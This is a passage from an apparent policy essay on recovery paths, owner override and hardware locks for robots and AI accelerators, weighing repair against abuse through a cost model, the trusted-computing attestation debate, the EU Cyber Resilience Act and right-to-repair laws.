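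Dividing control among several key holders can protect an owner as well as restrain one. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the system that verifies compliance with an AI agreement can also enforce it, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. An AI chip could use the same rule for both shutdown and recovery. A regulator acting alone then couldn't switch off a data centre or keep it off after a false alarm.

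The most promising penalty for unlocking a robot is to disable its dangerous functions. An owner could unlock the main computer and install any firmware, but a separate controller would then limit the arm to 250 millimetres per second, the usual maximum when a technician controls an industrial robot manually. The owner could still experiment and make repairs, and people nearby would keep most of their protection. Full speed would return only when the controller detected approved firmware. Similarly, an unlocked accelerator could lose its fast links to other chips, so that it could still do small jobs but not join a large training run. In both cases, the part that imposes the penalty must be protected from tampering by the owner.

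Requiring more approvals makes abuse harder but repair less reliable, as it does for licences that several regulators must sign. A maker can therefore set different rules for different changes. With two approving parties, either one could restore the current approved version alone, because this doesn't loosen any limit. Installing new firmware could require approval from both, and raising the speed limit could also require someone to be present at the robot.

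### What a recovery path is worth

A simple model with invented figures shows how the choice depends on the possible harm. A company owns 1,000 units, each with a 5% chance of needing recovery during its life, so it expects 50 to need it. Replacing a unit costs $30,000, while recovering it costs $200. Replacing all 50 would cost $1.5 million and recovering them would cost $10,000, so the company expects a recovery path to save $1.49 million.

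The path may also make a serious attack more likely. It is worth keeping if

*Nr*(*R* − *c*) > *pH*

where *N* is the number of units, *r* is the chance that each needs recovery, *R* and *c* are the costs of replacement and recovery, *p* is the probability of a serious attack that the path adds over the same period, and *H* is the loss from that attack. The table gives the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal.

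| Loss from an attack | Break-even added probability |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 30% |
| $50 million | 3% |
| $500 million | 0.3% |
| $5 billion | 0.03% |

An engineer might be able to argue that a recovery path adds less than a 3% chance of disaster. But an added chance of 0.03% means one extra disaster in about 3,400 fleets, and the maker would need records from many thousands of similar fleets to measure it. For the largest losses, the maker is therefore unlikely to have enough evidence to settle the question with this model.

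Its most serious omission is harm to third parties, which is the main reason not to leave the decision to the owner alone. A company worth $50 million can't lose more than that, even if its robots or servers cause $5 billion of harm to other people. If the recovery path adds a 1% chance of such an attack, the company expects to lose at most $500,000 and save $1.49 million, so it keeps the path. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $50 million. Compulsory insurance would bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's, but it wouldn't undo people's injuries.

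The model also leaves out lost work. If an idle unit costs $500 a day, and replacement takes 30 days while recovery takes one, the recovery path saves another $725,000 on 50 units. A 5% chance that one bad update disables all 1,000 units gives the same expected saving, but without the recovery path the company would then need 1,000 replacements at once, and the supplier might not have them.

Sealing has its own risks, which the model includes only if *p* is the difference in the chance of a loss between the two designs. If the sealed fleet's chance of a $5 billion loss were 0.1 percentage points higher because nobody could fix a flaw, sealing would add $5 million to expected losses. *p* would then be negative, and keeping the recovery path would save money and reduce harm.

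The path's design also changes *H*. Suppose an attacker has to visit each unit and can reach only ten before someone notices. If the harm is proportional to the number of units, a $50 million loss shrinks to $500,000, and the path is worth keeping even if an attack is certain. A $5 billion loss shrinks to $50 million, which raises the break-even probability from 0.03% to 3%. Preventing an attacker from opening many units at once may therefore matter more than whether the path exists.

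### Owner override

The dispute over who should control a device's security features is more than twenty years old. In the early 2000s, Microsoft and an industry consortium planned to add security hardware, including the chip now called a TPM, to PCs under the name "trusted computing". The plans included remote attestation. In *Trusted Computing*, a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Schoen (2003) accepted that the hardware could improve security but objected that attestation treated a computer's owner as one more attacker.

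At the time, if a bank's website required Microsoft's browser, a customer could get around this by using another browser that identified itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would let the website detect this and refuse service. Software companies could lock out rivals' products in the same way. Defenders of the plans replied that attestation was voluntary, but Schoen expected people to come under enormous pressure to attest.

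His solution was owner override, an early version of which appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). An owner who is physically at the computer and has the owner's credentials can make the chip sign an attestation with values the owner chose instead of the real ones. Malware can't do this, so a remote party can still detect changes the owner doesn't know about, though it can no longer detect those the owner made on purpose. In an office, the company owns the computers, so employees can't use the override against it.

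Schoen acknowledged that override gives up some uses of attestation. Attestation could no longer prevent cheating in online games, or let someone control what another person does with data sent to that person's computer. He thought the gain in competition and control was worth the loss. Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) agreed that override would remove most of the drawbacks of trusted computing and keep most of the security. One reader commented that owners wouldn't need it, because within weeks hardware modifications would let them send any attestation they liked.

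Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) made the strongest objection, that override defeats the purpose of attestation just as letting anyone forge certificates would defeat the purpose of certificates. The post argued that it would be simpler to ask for attestation to be removed. It also argued that Schoen had compared trusted computing with a world in which every service remained available without it, although some companies might offer a service only if they could check the customer's software.

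In December, Schoen (2003) conceded part of this in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. He recognised that an attacker could use a second computer with an override to vouch falsely for a victim's infected one. The chip maker's signature would then not be enough to make an attestation believable, and the remote party would also have to know in advance which key belonged to which computer.

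Schoen replied that people can register those keys separately. A company's IT manager, for example, knows which chip is in each machine and can still check them all. Schoen thought the extra work was justified to get chips that nobody can use against their owners, though he accepted that it might make attestation less useful for some purposes. He also mentioned a related proposal by Nikita Borisov, "Owner Gets Key", which would give the owner the key that signs attestations.

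The reply works when the owner and the verifier want the same thing. A company with 5,000 camera posts could register their keys, keep the override credentials to itself and still detect malware on any post. The reply fails when the verifier is checking the owner, and Unlimited Freedom was right about that use. A data-centre company could use the override to report that a power limit was still in place after removing it, and the regulator would learn from the registered key only which server sent the false report.

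The interests at stake also differ. Schoen was defending people who wanted to choose their own browser and could conceal their choice without hurting anyone else, but a robot's speed limit protects people who don't own the robot. A reasonable compromise is to let the owner change the firmware but not lie about it. The robot would report that someone had unlocked it, and a customer or insurer could then refuse to let it work near people. Schoen's objection to such pressure is convincing for browsers, but here the pressure would protect the people near the robot.

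In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a Linux Journal column, Schoen reported that the companies behind the plans had resisted his idea. According to his December message, some of them raised the practical problem that an attacker could trick the owner into using the override. A false work order can persuade a technician to hold down a service button in the same way. Schoen doubted that any design could give owners total control and also protect them from such tricks.

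### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, it applies to servers as well as robots. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give integrated circuits, motherboards and machinery as examples of products it covers. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists medical devices, motor vehicles, aviation products and defence among the exemptions, so the Act would not normally cover a ventilator or a drug pump.

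Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act's main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's July 2026 notice *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that the reporting duty covers products already on the market and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

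From December 2027, several requirements will make it difficult to sell a fully sealed product:

- **Updates.** Manufacturers must be able to fix flaws through security updates, normally free of charge. Where automatic installation is appropriate, it has to be on by default, but users can postpone updates or opt out.
- **Support period.** Manufacturers must handle flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. The Act's introduction notes that industrial control systems often last much longer than that.
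- **Availability.** Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.
- **Reset.** Users must be able to return the product to its original state.
- **Continued operation.** The product must protect its essential functions, even after an incident.

The Act also requires makers to limit the ways into a product, including its external interfaces. A maker could cite this to justify closing a repair port, but would still need another way to deliver updates and provide a reset. The Act doesn't specify whether the "original state" includes the original firmware. The sensible reading seems to be that a reset restores the factory settings but keeps the current firmware, because reinstalling the first version could bring back flaws that the maker had fixed.

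Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide new security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. An owner could then accept a security fix without also accepting a new licence fee. But the manufacturer decides what goes into each update. A lower power limit that prevents a fire may also be a safety fix without being a security fix, and the data-centre company could still refuse it.

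The Act requires products to protect their programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This protects a power limit from intruders, but not from a data-centre company that, as the user, wants to raise it. For robots, the Machinery Regulation's rule against intentional corruption comes closer to restraining the owner.

The Act does less for abandoned devices. A manufacturer that is about to close has to notify the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't have to give anyone its signing keys. The Act's introduction suggests that manufacturers consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will take over maintenance. Source code alone would not be enough to maintain a device with secure boot, because the new maintainer also needs the private key or a way to make the device accept a different one.

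Substantially changing an old product may also affect how long it is supported. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's non-binding guidance, such a change doesn't automatically restart or extend the support period, but the manufacturer has to reassess that period.

Older EU rules already set a longer minimum for many servers. A 2019 regulation on the environmental design of servers requires makers to provide the latest firmware security update free of charge until at least eight years after they sell the last unit of a model.

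### Right to repair and its exceptions

Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to repair products, or to give owners and independent workshops what they need to repair them. The EU's directive on the repair of goods (Directive 2024/1799), which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires makers of listed products to repair them at a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee has ended. Makers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate and objective reason. The list includes phones, washing machines, servers and data storage products, but not warehouse robots. The directive protects consumers, so a data-centre company gains no rights from it.

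New York's Digital Fair Repair Act, in force since December 2023, requires makers of many consumer electronics to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent repairers. Makers don't have to provide passwords or codes that bypass security features, and they can supply a complete assembly instead of separate parts if installing a part wrongly could injure someone. The law doesn't cover medical devices, motor vehicles or equipment sold only to businesses.

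These exceptions are reasonable, but a maker can apply them too broadly. If a robot's motor controller rejects every replacement sensor until the maker approves it with a code, the maker can describe the code as a security feature and charge for each repair. A fairer design would let any qualified technician pair a new sensor with the controller but require the maker's signature to change the speed limit. Technicians could then make ordinary repairs without being able to disable the safety function.

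A dispute over cars in Massachusetts ended in a similar compromise. In 2020, the state's voters approved a law that gave owners and independent repair shops remote access to vehicle data. In June 2023, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told car makers not to comply, because this access could let an attacker send commands, including steering and braking commands, to many vehicles at once. Two months later, it accepted a narrower solution in which repair shops connect over a short-range link such as Bluetooth. A mechanic has to be near the car to use this link, so an attacker can't use it to reach a whole fleet from a distance.
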